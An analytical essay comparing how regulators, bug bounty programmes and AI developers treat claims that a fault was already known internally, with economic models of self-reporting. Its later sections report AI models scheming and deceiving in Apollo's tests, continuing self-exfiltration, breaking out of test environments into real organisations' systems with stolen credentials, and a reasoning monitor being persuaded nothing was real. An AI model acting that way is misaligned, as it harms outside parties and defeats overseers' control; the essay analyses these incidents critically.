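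Evidence about the root cause could help either side. The plaintiffs could cite the wrong alloy as a reason to expect another leak. They could also cite the plant's log if it recorded several similar faults. The plant would do better to show that it had changed the purchasing specification and replaced every valve made of that alloy than to show when its inspector first noticed the drip.

A polluter has one other way to defeat a citizen suit, because the Act bars many of them if the government is already diligently prosecuting the same violations. After receiving the plaintiffs' notice, Laidlaw asked the state to sue it, and Laidlaw's own lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee. Laidlaw and the state settled for $100,000 on the last day before the citizens could file. The trial court held that this was not diligent prosecution. The bar could matter more after the 2025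 EPA memo, which, as Mondaq describes it, contemplates swift action to limit citizen suits that the agency considers abusive. A quick and lenient settlement may get a site to comply, but it may also shut out the people who complained, unless a court examines how the settlement came about.

### When reporting pays

Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) analyzes when a company that has broken a rule will report it. If the company reports, it pays a reduced fine *r* for certain. If it doesn't, it pays the full fine *f* only if the regulator catches it, which happens with probability *p*. A company that cares only about its expected fine will report if *r* ≤ *p* × *f*.

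With *p* = 0.2 and *f* = $100,000, silence costs $20,000 on average, so the company will report if the reduced fine is $20,000 or less.

If the regulator sets *r* at exactly $20,000, breaking the rule is no more attractive than before, because the company expects to lose $20,000 either way. If 100 companies break the rule and none reports, the regulator catches 20 and collects $2 million. If all 100 report, it still collects $2 million, but it also learns of the other 80 violations and can concentrate its investigators on companies that have not come forward. This is the main advantage of self-reporting in the model. It works only while the threat of inspection is credible, because a company that expects no inspection will not pay to confess.

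Under the Audit Policy, the chemical plant would pay $30,000 if it reported the violation and met all nine conditions, or $47,500 if it met all but the first. Both are more than the $20,000 it faces if it keeps quiet, so on these figures it would not report, even though the policy offers to waive all or most of its punishment.

Suppose the plant's managers know that a former employee is thinking of writing to the EPA. They might raise their estimate of the chance of discovery from 0.2 to 0.5, which would bring the expected cost of staying silent to $50,000.

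| Chance of discovery, *p* | Expected fine for silence | Report if it costs $30,000? | Report if it costs $47,500? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $10,000 | No | No |
| 0.2 | $20,000 | No | No |
| 0.4 | $40,000 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 | $50,000 | Yes | Yes |

In this example, the possibility of a whistleblower makes self-reporting worthwhile for the plant, which the EPA's reduction alone could not do. But once the former employee's letter reaches the EPA, the plant fails the fourth condition, and its cost of reporting goes back up to $100,000. Managers who expect a letter therefore have good reason to report at once. They also have a reason to talk the employee out of writing, which would bring *p* back down more cheaply. Laws that protect whistleblowers from retaliation support self-reporting partly by making it harder to keep employees from writing.

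A fall in *p* has the opposite effect. Aldhous (2026), in *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows*, describes the EPA as retreating from protecting clean air and water. If companies conclude that their chance of being caught has halved to 0.1, the EPA would have to offer the plant a fine of $10,000 or less to get it to report. The agency may therefore receive fewer disclosures even as it promotes them more.

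The model leaves out some things that matter to a company with an internal finding. Reporting an environmental violation also means correcting it within a deadline, and uses up the company's credit for similar violations for three years. Both make silence more attractive. On the other hand, a record that the company knew can raise the fine it faces if somebody else reports the violation first. If the March log entry would lead the EPA to double the plant's penalty to $200,000, silence costs $40,000 on average even at *p* = 0.2, and the $30,000 offer becomes worth taking. (A legal duty to report, such as developers now have for some serious AI incidents, can have a similar effect, because silence is then a violation in itself.)

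### Whether companies that report go on to comply

The EPA judged the Audit Policy a success in 2000. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and 88% of respondents to a survey of users said they would use the policy again. Companies could be expected to favour a policy that had reduced their fines, and their survey answers do not show that they polluted less afterwards.

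Michael Toffel and Jodi Short studied that question in *Coerced Confessions* (2008), using data on the policy's users. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently been through one of several kinds of enforcement action, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both results fit Kaplow and Shavell's model, because enforcement presumably raises a company's estimate of *p*, and immunity lowers *r*. The results also suggest that many "voluntary" disclosures came from companies that already believed regulators were watching them.

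Their *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) followed facilities after they disclosed violations. Careful companies may be more likely to disclose, so Toffel and Short matched disclosing facilities with similar ones that had not disclosed, and compared how each group's record changed over time. They found that regulators moved inspections away from the disclosing facilities, and that those facilities improved their compliance with the rules and their environmental performance, measured partly by accidental releases of toxic chemicals. On average, the regulators' trust seems to have been justified.

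Compliance is hard to measure when inspectors visit one group less often, because facilities with fewer inspections have fewer chances to be caught. The toxic release figures are a useful second measure because they do not depend on inspections, although companies report them themselves. Matching can pair facilities of similar size, industry and past record, but the data would not show that a new manager had decided both to disclose violations and to clean up. The disclosure would then be a sign of the improvement but not its cause.

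Companies also vary widely around this average. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied which companies kept their promises to police themselves, using a sample of industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Companies were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. A regulator that cuts inspections for everyone who discloses could therefore remove some of the pressure to follow through. It would also relax oversight of some companies with poor records, which are less likely to keep their promises.

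*Big Field, Small Potatoes*, the 2004 study that described the state privilege laws, also found that violations disclosed under the Audit Policy were typically minor compared with those the EPA detected itself. Companies may find mostly small problems when they audit themselves, or they may disclose only the small ones. A company's prompt disclosure of a late form is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a leaking tank.

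The companies in these studies went to the regulator and accepted conditions in return for a lower penalty. A company that first mentions its internal finding after an outsider has reported the same failure has done neither. The improvement Toffel and Short found is no reason to expect that company to improve, and if it has a poor record, their 2010 results are a reason to doubt that it will.

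## Software security: reports rejected as duplicates of known flaws

Security researchers who report a flaw in a company's software often hear that the company already knew about it. This usually costs them money, because many companies run bug bounties, schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and an earlier internal finding can cancel the reward. When a regulator is involved, such a finding may instead lower the company's penalty.

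In a bug bounty program, a company publishes a list of products that researchers may test and a range of rewards. A researcher who finds a flaw sends in the steps to reproduce it, usually through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. Staff at the company or the platform check that the flaw is real, rate how serious it is and look for an earlier record of it. If they find that the flaw was already reported or known internally, they normally close the new report as a duplicate and pay nothing.

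Companies pay only for the first report of a flaw because later ones usually add little. Paying for every report would also let a researcher share a flaw with five friends and collect six payments. The rule can be harsh, though. Google's *Duplicates* mentions a case where someone else had reported the same flaw only seconds earlier.

When another researcher reported the flaw first, the platform has both reports and a record of when each arrived. The company can let the second researcher read the original report or cite its number, according to HackerOne's *Duplicate Reports*. But when the company says its own staff found the flaw first, the evidence is a ticket in its private tracking system, and the company avoids paying the bounty if the claim is accepted.

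### Proving that the company knew first

HackerOne's *Bug Bounty Maturity Framework* says a company should call a report an internal duplicate only if it can show that it already knew about the flaw. As evidence, the company can send the researcher a written statement with the internal ticket's reference number and date, a summary cleared for outsiders or, where its rules allow, a redacted screenshot. The evidence should be clearly dated and refer to the same root cause as the researcher's report. HackerOne does not enforce this guidance.

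Practice varies. Under GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, staff at the software company GitLab check for an existing internal issue and include a link to it in their reply. By contrast, Rao, in *My finding was marked Duplicate and I disagree*, explains that the Cantina platform does not show researchers the original finding, and that a complaint without new proof might not change the decision. Such proof could be a different root cause or a different method of attack. The researcher therefore has to show that a report differs from a document they cannot read. (A contractor who complains to the NRC about a problem already in a plant's records is in much the same position.)

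A screenshot of an internal ticket is weak proof if the researcher suspects that the company wrote the ticket after receiving the report. The company has a stronger case if it gave the record to someone else before the dispute. In *Duplicate, related or known vulnerability reports*, Anderson recommends that companies on the Intigriti platform give its triage team a list of known flaws. Anderson's aim is to catch duplicates early, but a dated copy held by the platform is also much harder to falsify.

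A company that does not want to share its unfixed flaws could instead publish a cryptographic hash of each ticket, a short string computed from the text that does not reveal what was written. If the company later produces the ticket, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the text is unchanged. HackerOne does not list hashes among its forms of evidence. A hash would prove only that the text existed when the hash was published. The ticket could still be too vague to describe the researcher's flaw, as with "login page behaves oddly."

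Intigriti and Bugcrowd decide whether two reports describe the same flaw by asking whether the fix for one would also remove the other. Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* gives the example of a researcher who finds the same type of flaw in ten parts of an application. If each needs its own change to the code, the company should pay for all ten. If a single change would add a missing protection throughout the application, the company should pay only for the first report. Bugcrowd does not count a filter that blocks all ten attacks as a single fix, because the application behind the filter is still vulnerable. HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards* instead recommend full payment for the first three reports of a widespread flaw and a single bonus for the rest.

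A company running a bug bounty gains from defining a problem broadly, because it can then reject many new reports as duplicates of one old ticket. In the NRC and EPA cases, a company usually gained from a narrow definition.

A researcher who disagrees can ask for the ticket's date, argue that the flaw needs a separate fix, or ask the platform to mediate. GitLab's *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)* tells support staff to send such disputes back to HackerOne rather than review the report again themselves. The researcher may get the best evidence by retrying the attack after the company releases its fix. If the attack still works, either the ticket described a different flaw or the fix failed. HackerOne treats a bypass of a completed fix as a new flaw, so the researcher may then have a claim to a reward.

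Researchers often cannot make the dispute public. Nondisclosure is the default for Bugcrowd's on-demand bounties, and its disclosure rules also cover duplicates. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* let a company turn off disclosure for every report, including duplicates. A company can therefore refuse to pay for a report because it contained nothing new, and still stop the researcher from publishing it. Secrecy makes sense while attackers can still exploit the flaw, but much less once the company has fixed it. Google writes in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that "we buy bugs, not silence". It too rewards researchers only if they allow time for a fix, but it does not try to control which flaws they disclose.

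Microsoft has removed much of the reason to argue about who knew first. It used to pay only 10% of the normal reward for a flaw it already knew about internally. In April 2019, it announced that the first outside researcher to report such a flaw would get the full amount, because it is useful to know what outsiders can find (Microsoft, 2019). Microsoft's online terms in July 2026 still allow a reward for a known flaw if the company had not released a fix. Microsoft sometimes pays for information it already has, but it gains nothing by producing an old internal record of the flaw, and the researcher has no reason to ask for one.

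### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay for

OpenAI and Anthropic each run separate bounties for security flaws and for safety failures. In November 2025, OpenAI offered credit under its security bounty to the first person to report a unique flaw that led to a change in its code or configuration. OpenAI also adopted Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms* for the bounty, which reward only a "previously unknown issue" and let the company running the bounty evaluate each report. A flaw OpenAI already knew about would therefore normally earn nothing, and the terms set no standard for proving that OpenAI knew.

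In March 2026, OpenAI added a public bounty for safety and abuse risks (OpenAI, 2026). It covers, for example, text planted by an attacker that makes an AI agent leak a user's private information, if the attack works at least half the time. The announcement does not mention known issues. But SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the programme follows the security bounty's rules, with some additions, so the exclusion of known issues presumably applies there too. Rewards go up to $7,500, at OpenAI's discretion.

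OpenAI pays more for a universal jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards on a range of questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person whose prompt worked on all five of its biology questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) made this an ongoing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000.

Under its security policy of 7 May 2026, Anthropic pays only for the first report of a flaw that its staff can reproduce, and pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. The policy also says that Anthropic is working on a broad repair for flaws that let commands get past the permission prompt in Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic still welcomes reports of these flaws, but will probably close a report as a duplicate if the repair would fix the flaw.

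Researchers at least learn this before they start work. But the notice covers a whole class of flaws, so Anthropic could truthfully say that it knew about the class and still may first learn of a particular flaw from an outside researcher. Whether it is fair to call that researcher's report a duplicate depends on a repair that was unfinished when Anthropic wrote the notice.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each "novel" universal jailbreak but does not define "novel". Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks Anthropic has already dealt with. If Anthropic claimed to have found a participant's jailbreak first, the participant would need its permission to dispute the details in public.

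Some AI bug bounties exclude most of these problems. Google's doesn't cover jailbreaks, alignment issues or prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, but the company still encourages researchers to report them.

### How many flaws are left

A single internal duplicate, like the chemical plant's single log entry, is weak evidence about the company's search as a whole. The company can normally claim only to have found the flaw, not to have fixed it, because a researcher could not have reproduced a flaw that the company had already removed.

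The proportion of duplicates among all outside reports is more useful, because it can give a rough estimate of how many flaws nobody has found. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and count the marked ones. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population.

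For software, let *n1* be the number of flaws the company found, *n2* the number outsiders found and *m* the number both found. The estimated total is

*N* = *n1* × *n2* / *m*

Suppose the company found 40 flaws and outsiders found 10, of which 8 were duplicates of the company's. The company had found 80% of the flaws that outsiders found, so its search may catch about 80% of all flaws. If 40 is about 80% of the total, the total is about 50. Together they have found 40 + 10 − 8 = 42 flaws, which would leave about 8 unfound.

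With so few outside reports, one or two classifications can change the result considerably.

| Duplicates among the 10 outside reports | Estimated total | Estimated flaws still unfound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0 |
| 9 | 44 | 3 |
| 8 | 50 | 8 |
| 7 | 57 | 14 |
| 6 | 67 | 23 |

The company usually decides which reports are duplicates. If its staff mistakenly closed two of the eight as duplicates, the estimated number of flaws still unfound rises from 8 to about 23. A broad definition of "duplicate" therefore saves the company money and makes its search look better.

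The formula also assumes that the two searches are independent and that all flaws are about equally easy to find, and neither is likely to hold. Suppose the product has 100 flaws, with 50 in the login page and 50 in an update system that nobody has examined. If both sides search only the login page and get the results above, the estimate is still 50 flaws in total and 8 unfound, when 58 are actually unfound. The high overlap suggests that few flaws remain unfound in the login page, but it is not evidence about the update system.

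Companies and researchers often look in the same places. A bounty's list of eligible products steers researchers toward certain systems, and both sides find the easy flaws first. If they also use the same automated tools, they will probably miss the same flaws. This overlap makes the estimate too low, so it is safer to read it as a minimum.

The estimate can also be too high. If the company publishes its known flaws, researchers have little reason to report them, so there will be fewer duplicates even if the company searched very well. The calculation should also leave out flaws that the company fixed before the researchers began. If it had already fixed 20 of its 40 known flaws, outsiders could only rediscover the other 20. The estimate for flaws still in the product is then 20 × 10 / 8 = 25, including only 3 that nobody has found.

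### The danger of a flaw that everyone inside knows about

One objection to rejecting duplicates is that a known flaw endangers users until the company fixes it. An outsider's report makes the fix more urgent because it shows that people outside the company can find the flaw, and an attacker could find it without reporting it.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, measured how often different people find the same flaw, using more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including web browsers and Google's Android. They estimated that at least two parties independently discover 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. For Android alone, the figure was about 14% within 60 days and 20% within 90 days.

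Ablon and Bogart (2017) found a much lower rate in their RAND study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. They had access to about 200 secret flaws for which working attacks existed, and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year.

The two studies covered different sets of flaws. People who collect secret flaws for attacks probably favour ones that others are unlikely to find, whereas many researchers were examining the browsers and Android at the same time. At the RAND rate, if a company had 40 known and unfixed flaws, someone else would find about two of them within a year. At the higher estimates, they would find six to eight. Public records miss discoveries by attackers who keep quiet, so the real figures could be higher. Both studies predate AI tools that search code for flaws, which have presumably made rediscovery more common.

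A company can reasonably reply that it cannot fix everything at once and that a hurried fix may break something else. Disclosure deadlines limit how long it can delay a fix for these reasons. Project Zero, a security research team at Google, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the company releases a fix in time, the team usually waits another 30 days so that users can install it. The 90 days run from the team's report, so a company that already knew about the flaw gets no extra time and has less excuse for missing the deadline.

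Since July 2025, Project Zero has also been trying out a policy of announcing that it has reported a flaw within about a week of doing so. The announcement names the company and the product but gives no technical details. It creates a public record of when the outside report arrived, so only the date of the company's ticket is in doubt.

Disclosure deadlines can hurt the users they are meant to protect. In January 2015, Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release its fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. For those two days, attackers had the details while users had no official fix. Supporters of deadlines would answer that some companies would otherwise leave flaws open for years. A short extension for companies that have a fix ready and a release date set seems a sensible compromise, and Project Zero added one to its policy the following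 month.

HackerOne suggests that its better-run programmes limit how long an open flaw can justify calling new reports duplicates: 90 days for critical flaws, 180 days for serious ones and a year for everything else. After that, the company would pay the next person who reports the flaw, in full or in part. A company that failed to act on an internal finding could therefore no longer use it to deny outsiders any payment. Similarly, the NRC's draft revision would judge a firm's correction from the day the firm first knew of the problem.

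### When an AI flaw has no single fix

These rules depend on knowing whether one fix resolves both reports, which is often hard to tell for failures in an AI model's behaviour. OpenAI says it excludes model safety from its security bounty because such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". If a company retrains a model to refuse one harmful request, the model may still answer a reworded version. The company could call a report of the reworded version a duplicate because it already knew that the model sometimes gives harmful answers, but by that definition almost every safety report would be a duplicate.

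Longpre and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that flaw reporting for general-purpose AI systems lags far behind software security. They propose a standard report form that includes the system's version and when the flaw appeared. They want developers to accept reports of a wide range of flaws and to protect good-faith researchers from legal action. They also propose shared arrangements for passing a report to everyone it affects, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

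A standard form would make claims of prior knowledge easier to check. If the company recorded its internal findings on the same form used for outside reports, a researcher could compare the two line by line, including the model version and how often the failure occurred. An internal test in which a model misbehaved once in 1,000 attempts is a poor match for an outside report of misbehavior in half of all attempts, even if both descriptions use the same words.

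Sharing reports would also show that a flaw known to one company can be unknown to another. Suppose a jailbreak works on three companies' models, but only one company already knows about it. If a researcher reports it only to that company, which closes the report as a duplicate and keeps it confidential, the other two won't learn about the jailbreak from the report.

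## Anthropic: a fault reported as fixed before release and an incident its first review missed

Retraining an AI model may not completely remove a harmful behaviour, so a developer that claims a fix needs to test the model again. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had already noticed and largely corrected a failure that an outside tester had found in its model Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic had no results from that tester for the version it released.

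### Apollo's advice on an early Claude Opus 4

Anthropic described the episode in its *System Card* (2025), which reports a model's tests and safety findings. The company said it had hired Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and sabotage, to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment. Apollo tested an early snapshot, a version of the model saved during training.

In its tests, Apollo puts a model in a fictional workplace, usually gives it a goal, and checks whether it deceives or sabotages the people in charge, which Apollo calls scheming. In some tests the instructions only state the goal. In others they strongly emphasize the goal, for example by telling the model that its goal is to advance renewable energy and that nothing else matters.

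The snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. It sometimes kept up the deception when asked follow-up questions, and in some runs it forged legal documents or left hidden notes for later versions of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Apollo still advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, internally or externally.

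Anthropic replied that the findings largely matched what its staff had observed. It attributed most of the behaviour to the snapshot's excessive obedience to harmful system prompts, the top-level instructions a developer gives a model. Staff had not yet corrected this obedience when Apollo ran its tests. Anthropic also objected that most of the tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", that none used the kind of prompt an ordinary assistant would have, and that details such as toy company names made the scenarios artificial. It still called the increase over its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, highly concerning.

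While investigating the obedience problem, staff found that they had accidentally left out the only dataset with harmful system prompts from finetuning, the later training that shapes how a model behaves. Anthropic did not think this was the only cause, and fixing the problem took several other changes to the training. In one group of tests, the prompt told the model to help an app sell sham medical products. Early snapshots almost always complied, but the final version complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

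For scenarios like Apollo's, Anthropic relied partly on an automated audit, in which another AI model plays the user and tries to provoke bad behaviour. It collected 414 transcripts of the final version this way. From these and other tests, Anthropic concluded that it behaved roughly like other deployed models.

### How much the reply answered

In its reply, Anthropic concedes that the early version had the fault. A charge of concealment would be mostly unfounded, because Anthropic itself published Apollo's advice, including the most damaging sentence. It also seems unlikely that Anthropic was unaware of the fault, since the system card gives many examples from its own tests. But Anthropic did not date those observations when it made the claim, so outsiders cannot tell how much its staff knew before Apollo reported.

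The evidence on how well Anthropic finds problems is mixed. It caught the obedience problem in testing before release, but nobody noticed that a dataset was missing when staff trained the early snapshots. A routine comparison of the planned and actual training data might have caught the omission sooner.

The hardest question to answer was whether the released model still had the fault. A contributor to *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it strange that Anthropic would hire Apollo, receive such a warning and then not hire it again to test the final version. The contributor praised the system card overall and thought companies that admitted no risks were far worse.

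Anthropic could not have repeated the tests itself because, according to its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Apollo had not shared their full details. Keeping the details private prevents a developer from training a model to pass those specific tests. The automated audit lacked this protection because Anthropic had used the same tools to write a few dozen training prompts, though it says these were too few to affect the model much. That is plausible, but a retest by Apollo would have been better evidence.

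Apollo Research also tested the released model and published the results in *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* on 19 June 2025, after the release. Apollo compared the two versions on seven tasks. When the instructions did not push the model towards its goal, or gave it no goal, the released version schemed about half as often as the early one. When the instructions pushed hard, the overall rate did not change significantly. The released version schemed less on four tasks and more on three.

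Anthropic had made real progress, but the claim that the model was in line with others was too generous in one respect, because even the halved rate was higher than that of any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. The claim may be more accurate when the comparison is with other companies' most capable models, since Apollo found that more capable models schemed more on average.

The results also raise doubt about Anthropic's diagnosis. If excessive obedience had caused most of the scheming, retraining against it should have helped most where the instructions were most forceful, but Apollo found the improvement where they were least forceful. Anthropic may have taught the model to refuse only plainly harmful instructions, and an order to promote renewable energy at all costs isn't plainly harmful. In that case, the fault Anthropic found and fixed was related to the one Apollo reported, but narrower.

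Apollo also had doubts about its own advice. It did not know how Anthropic had trained the snapshot or what safeguards it planned, and it found it hard to predict real-world behaviour from simple invented scenarios. With hindsight, it would have advised Anthropic to investigate where the scheming came from and do more safety training before deploying the model. Anthropic did at least some of this. The softer advice makes releasing the model easier to defend, but it does not make up for the missing retest.

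Anthropic also disclosed a fault that it had not fully fixed before release. Its system card reports that once Opus 4 believed it had begun copying itself out of the company's servers, it would generally continue. Staff added training against this very late, so the behaviour was still largely present at release. Anthropic argued that its security was good enough to stop such an attempt and that the model rarely started one, though a critic can dispute that argument.

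### Three break-ins found after OpenAI's disclosure

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar, and stopped running such tests the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents. It notified the organisations involved on 27 July and published an account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July.

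In the tests, a model had to break into a machine on an invented network and retrieve a piece of hidden information. In its instructions, Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environments.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the invented target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped once it concluded the target was real.

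Anthropic contrasted these incidents with OpenAI's. Among other differences, it said it had discovered them through "a proactive review" when the affected organisations had noticed nothing. In the same account, it acknowledged that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted the review.

Whether the finding counts as Anthropic's own depends on what it is supposed to prove. No outsider had reported the break-ins, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not detected them. OpenAI's disclosure was about its own models, so it would have been a missed opportunity for Anthropic only if Anthropic had failed to act on it. Anthropic deserves credit for acting within two days, telling the people affected and publishing the results.

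Anthropic deserves much less credit for its routine monitoring. Some of the runs dated from April, and Anthropic had held their transcripts ever since. In all four runs involving Opus 4.7, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that it was attacking a real system. Apparently nobody had read this, or nobody had understood it. If so, nobody had identified the problem by the NRC's test, so the transcripts were not an internal finding. Anthropic said that a more thorough review of transcripts or network logs could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

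Refusing credit to a company that searches after a competitor's accident would be a mistake, because every developer should search at that point. But a search that began because of someone else's bad news does not show that the company would have found the problem without it. (The NRC has the same difficulty with mixed identification.)

### The transcripts that the July review missed

On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and revised its account of the other three.

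| | 30 July account | 9 September account |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts searched | 141,006 | About 481 million |
| Incidents | 3 | 4 |
| Test runs involved | 6 | 7 |
| Earliest incident | April 2026 | January 2026 |
| Explanation | Mainly an operational failure; the models believed they were in a simulation | The same open connection, plus biased reasoning and recklessness in the models |
| Internal model's decision to stop | An encouraging sign | Possibly luck |

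In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The July review missed this because it relied on an agentic search, in which AI software decides where to look, and the search overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

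Outsiders therefore had a part in both discoveries. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the July review, and the preparations for METR's investigation revealed the incident that review had missed. Under the FAA's rules, a discovery made while preparing for an inspection would ordinarily come too late. Anthropic's case is better because it had invited METR in without being required to.

The July review failed mainly at choosing which transcripts to read. The 141,006 runs it covered were only those that the search had found, so staff could not have found an incident in any other transcript, however carefully they read. Anthropic had described them as the runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, which readers would naturally have taken to mean all such runs.

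A company's claim to have reviewed a very large number of records deserves weight only if the records come from the right places. The next time Anthropic reports a search that found no problems, outsiders should ask how it drew up the list of records to search and who checked that the list was complete. They should ask other developers the same questions, but there is more reason to ask Anthropic because it has already made this mistake once.

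Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, made a second, narrower claim. Automated monitors had checked transcripts from recent internal tests of unreleased models and found that models had used setup errors in some closed environments, but none of these errors had led to a break-in outside. The disclosure nine days later does not contradict this, because the fourth incident happened in January in a contractor's environment, though a reader who remembered only that Anthropic had checked its transcripts would have been too reassured.

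The September search was much better designed. It covered all transcripts from the team that runs Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, along with many other evaluations, training environments and logs. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

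Finding the known incidents again is a useful check, but four is a small number. A search that caught three-quarters of such incidents would still catch all four about 32% of the time, and one that caught half would catch all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to catch than unfamiliar incidents.

Anthropic's wording also does not rule out less severe cases. The September account does not cover a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had reported from its own testing of Mythos 5. Anthropic said it planned to assess the transcripts from that testing too.

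### A revised explanation

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developer intends. It said the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they attacked were part of the exercise. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them.

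Several experiments had changed Anthropic's view. Staff edited the evidence in Mythos 5's transcript and reran the model from chosen points. Stronger evidence that the environment was real did little to change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Staff also showed individual outputs from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

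The internal model also looked worse. In July, Anthropic had cited the fact that this model stopped as one reason for cautious optimism, but it continued the attack in most cases when staff reran it. Opus 4.7 did somewhat better, because it was far less likely to proceed once staff added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a company commentary, argues that the September document contradicts the July explanation. That is fair as far as the models' beliefs are concerned. It is less fair about the open connection, because Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been properly sealed.

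Anthropic said its wish to disclose quickly had limited both its search and its analysis in July. It had good reason to publish the incidents within a week, because the affected organisations needed to secure their systems. But none of them needed to know what the models had believed. Anthropic could have left that question open, and the July account would have needed less correction. It did warn readers in July that the account reflected its understanding at the time.

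Anthropic also used a form of the prior-finding defence in September. It said the two faults were more serious instances of behaviour described in its earlier system cards, not a new kind of failure. Claude Fable 5, for example, had justified price-fixing in a business test after describing the practice as unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. So Anthropic had been open about the milder cases, but any that came before the break-ins were also warnings. Anthropic admitted that its tests before release had not revealed how serious the problem was.

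Anthropic's newer models still took harmful actions in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of cases. The newer models always said first that their environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict behaviour on real systems.

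Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. It found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which may explain some of the improvement. Anthropic therefore has a partial remedy, but under the NRC's standard for root causes it would have trouble arguing that the problem will not recur.

Anthropic's other defences would probably have helped. New monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably in tests, and the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the first three incidents. Developers often switch such filters off during cybersecurity tests, though, to measure what a model can do without them. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. The September search also used Claude to read transcripts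 and did catch that incident, but the monitor's failure is a reason not to rely on AI reviewers alone.

### METR's investigation

Anthropic was discussing an outside review with METR in July, and the two had signed an agreement by 9 September. The agreement lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who are free to share confidential information. In July, Anthropic had also offered access to the models. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

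An important strength of these terms is that METR gets access to transcripts beyond the known incidents, so it can look for what Anthropic missed as well as check what it found. The main weakness is that Anthropic could refuse an extension, although a refusal would look bad after its public promise.

METR does not appear to have published any findings about the incidents by December 2026. Its 5 November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research came from a separate investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That report is therefore not an outside check on the break-ins.

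The November report is still relevant, because Anthropic removed parts of it before publication. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, complained that the missing parts included the analysis of what might slow the research down, and quoted METR's statement that the redactions covered some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. Anthropic may have had sound commercial or security reasons. But readers have to take those conclusions partly on trust, and the same could happen with the report on the incidents. (Apollo, too, needed Anthropic's permission to publish its comparison of the two versions of Opus 4.)

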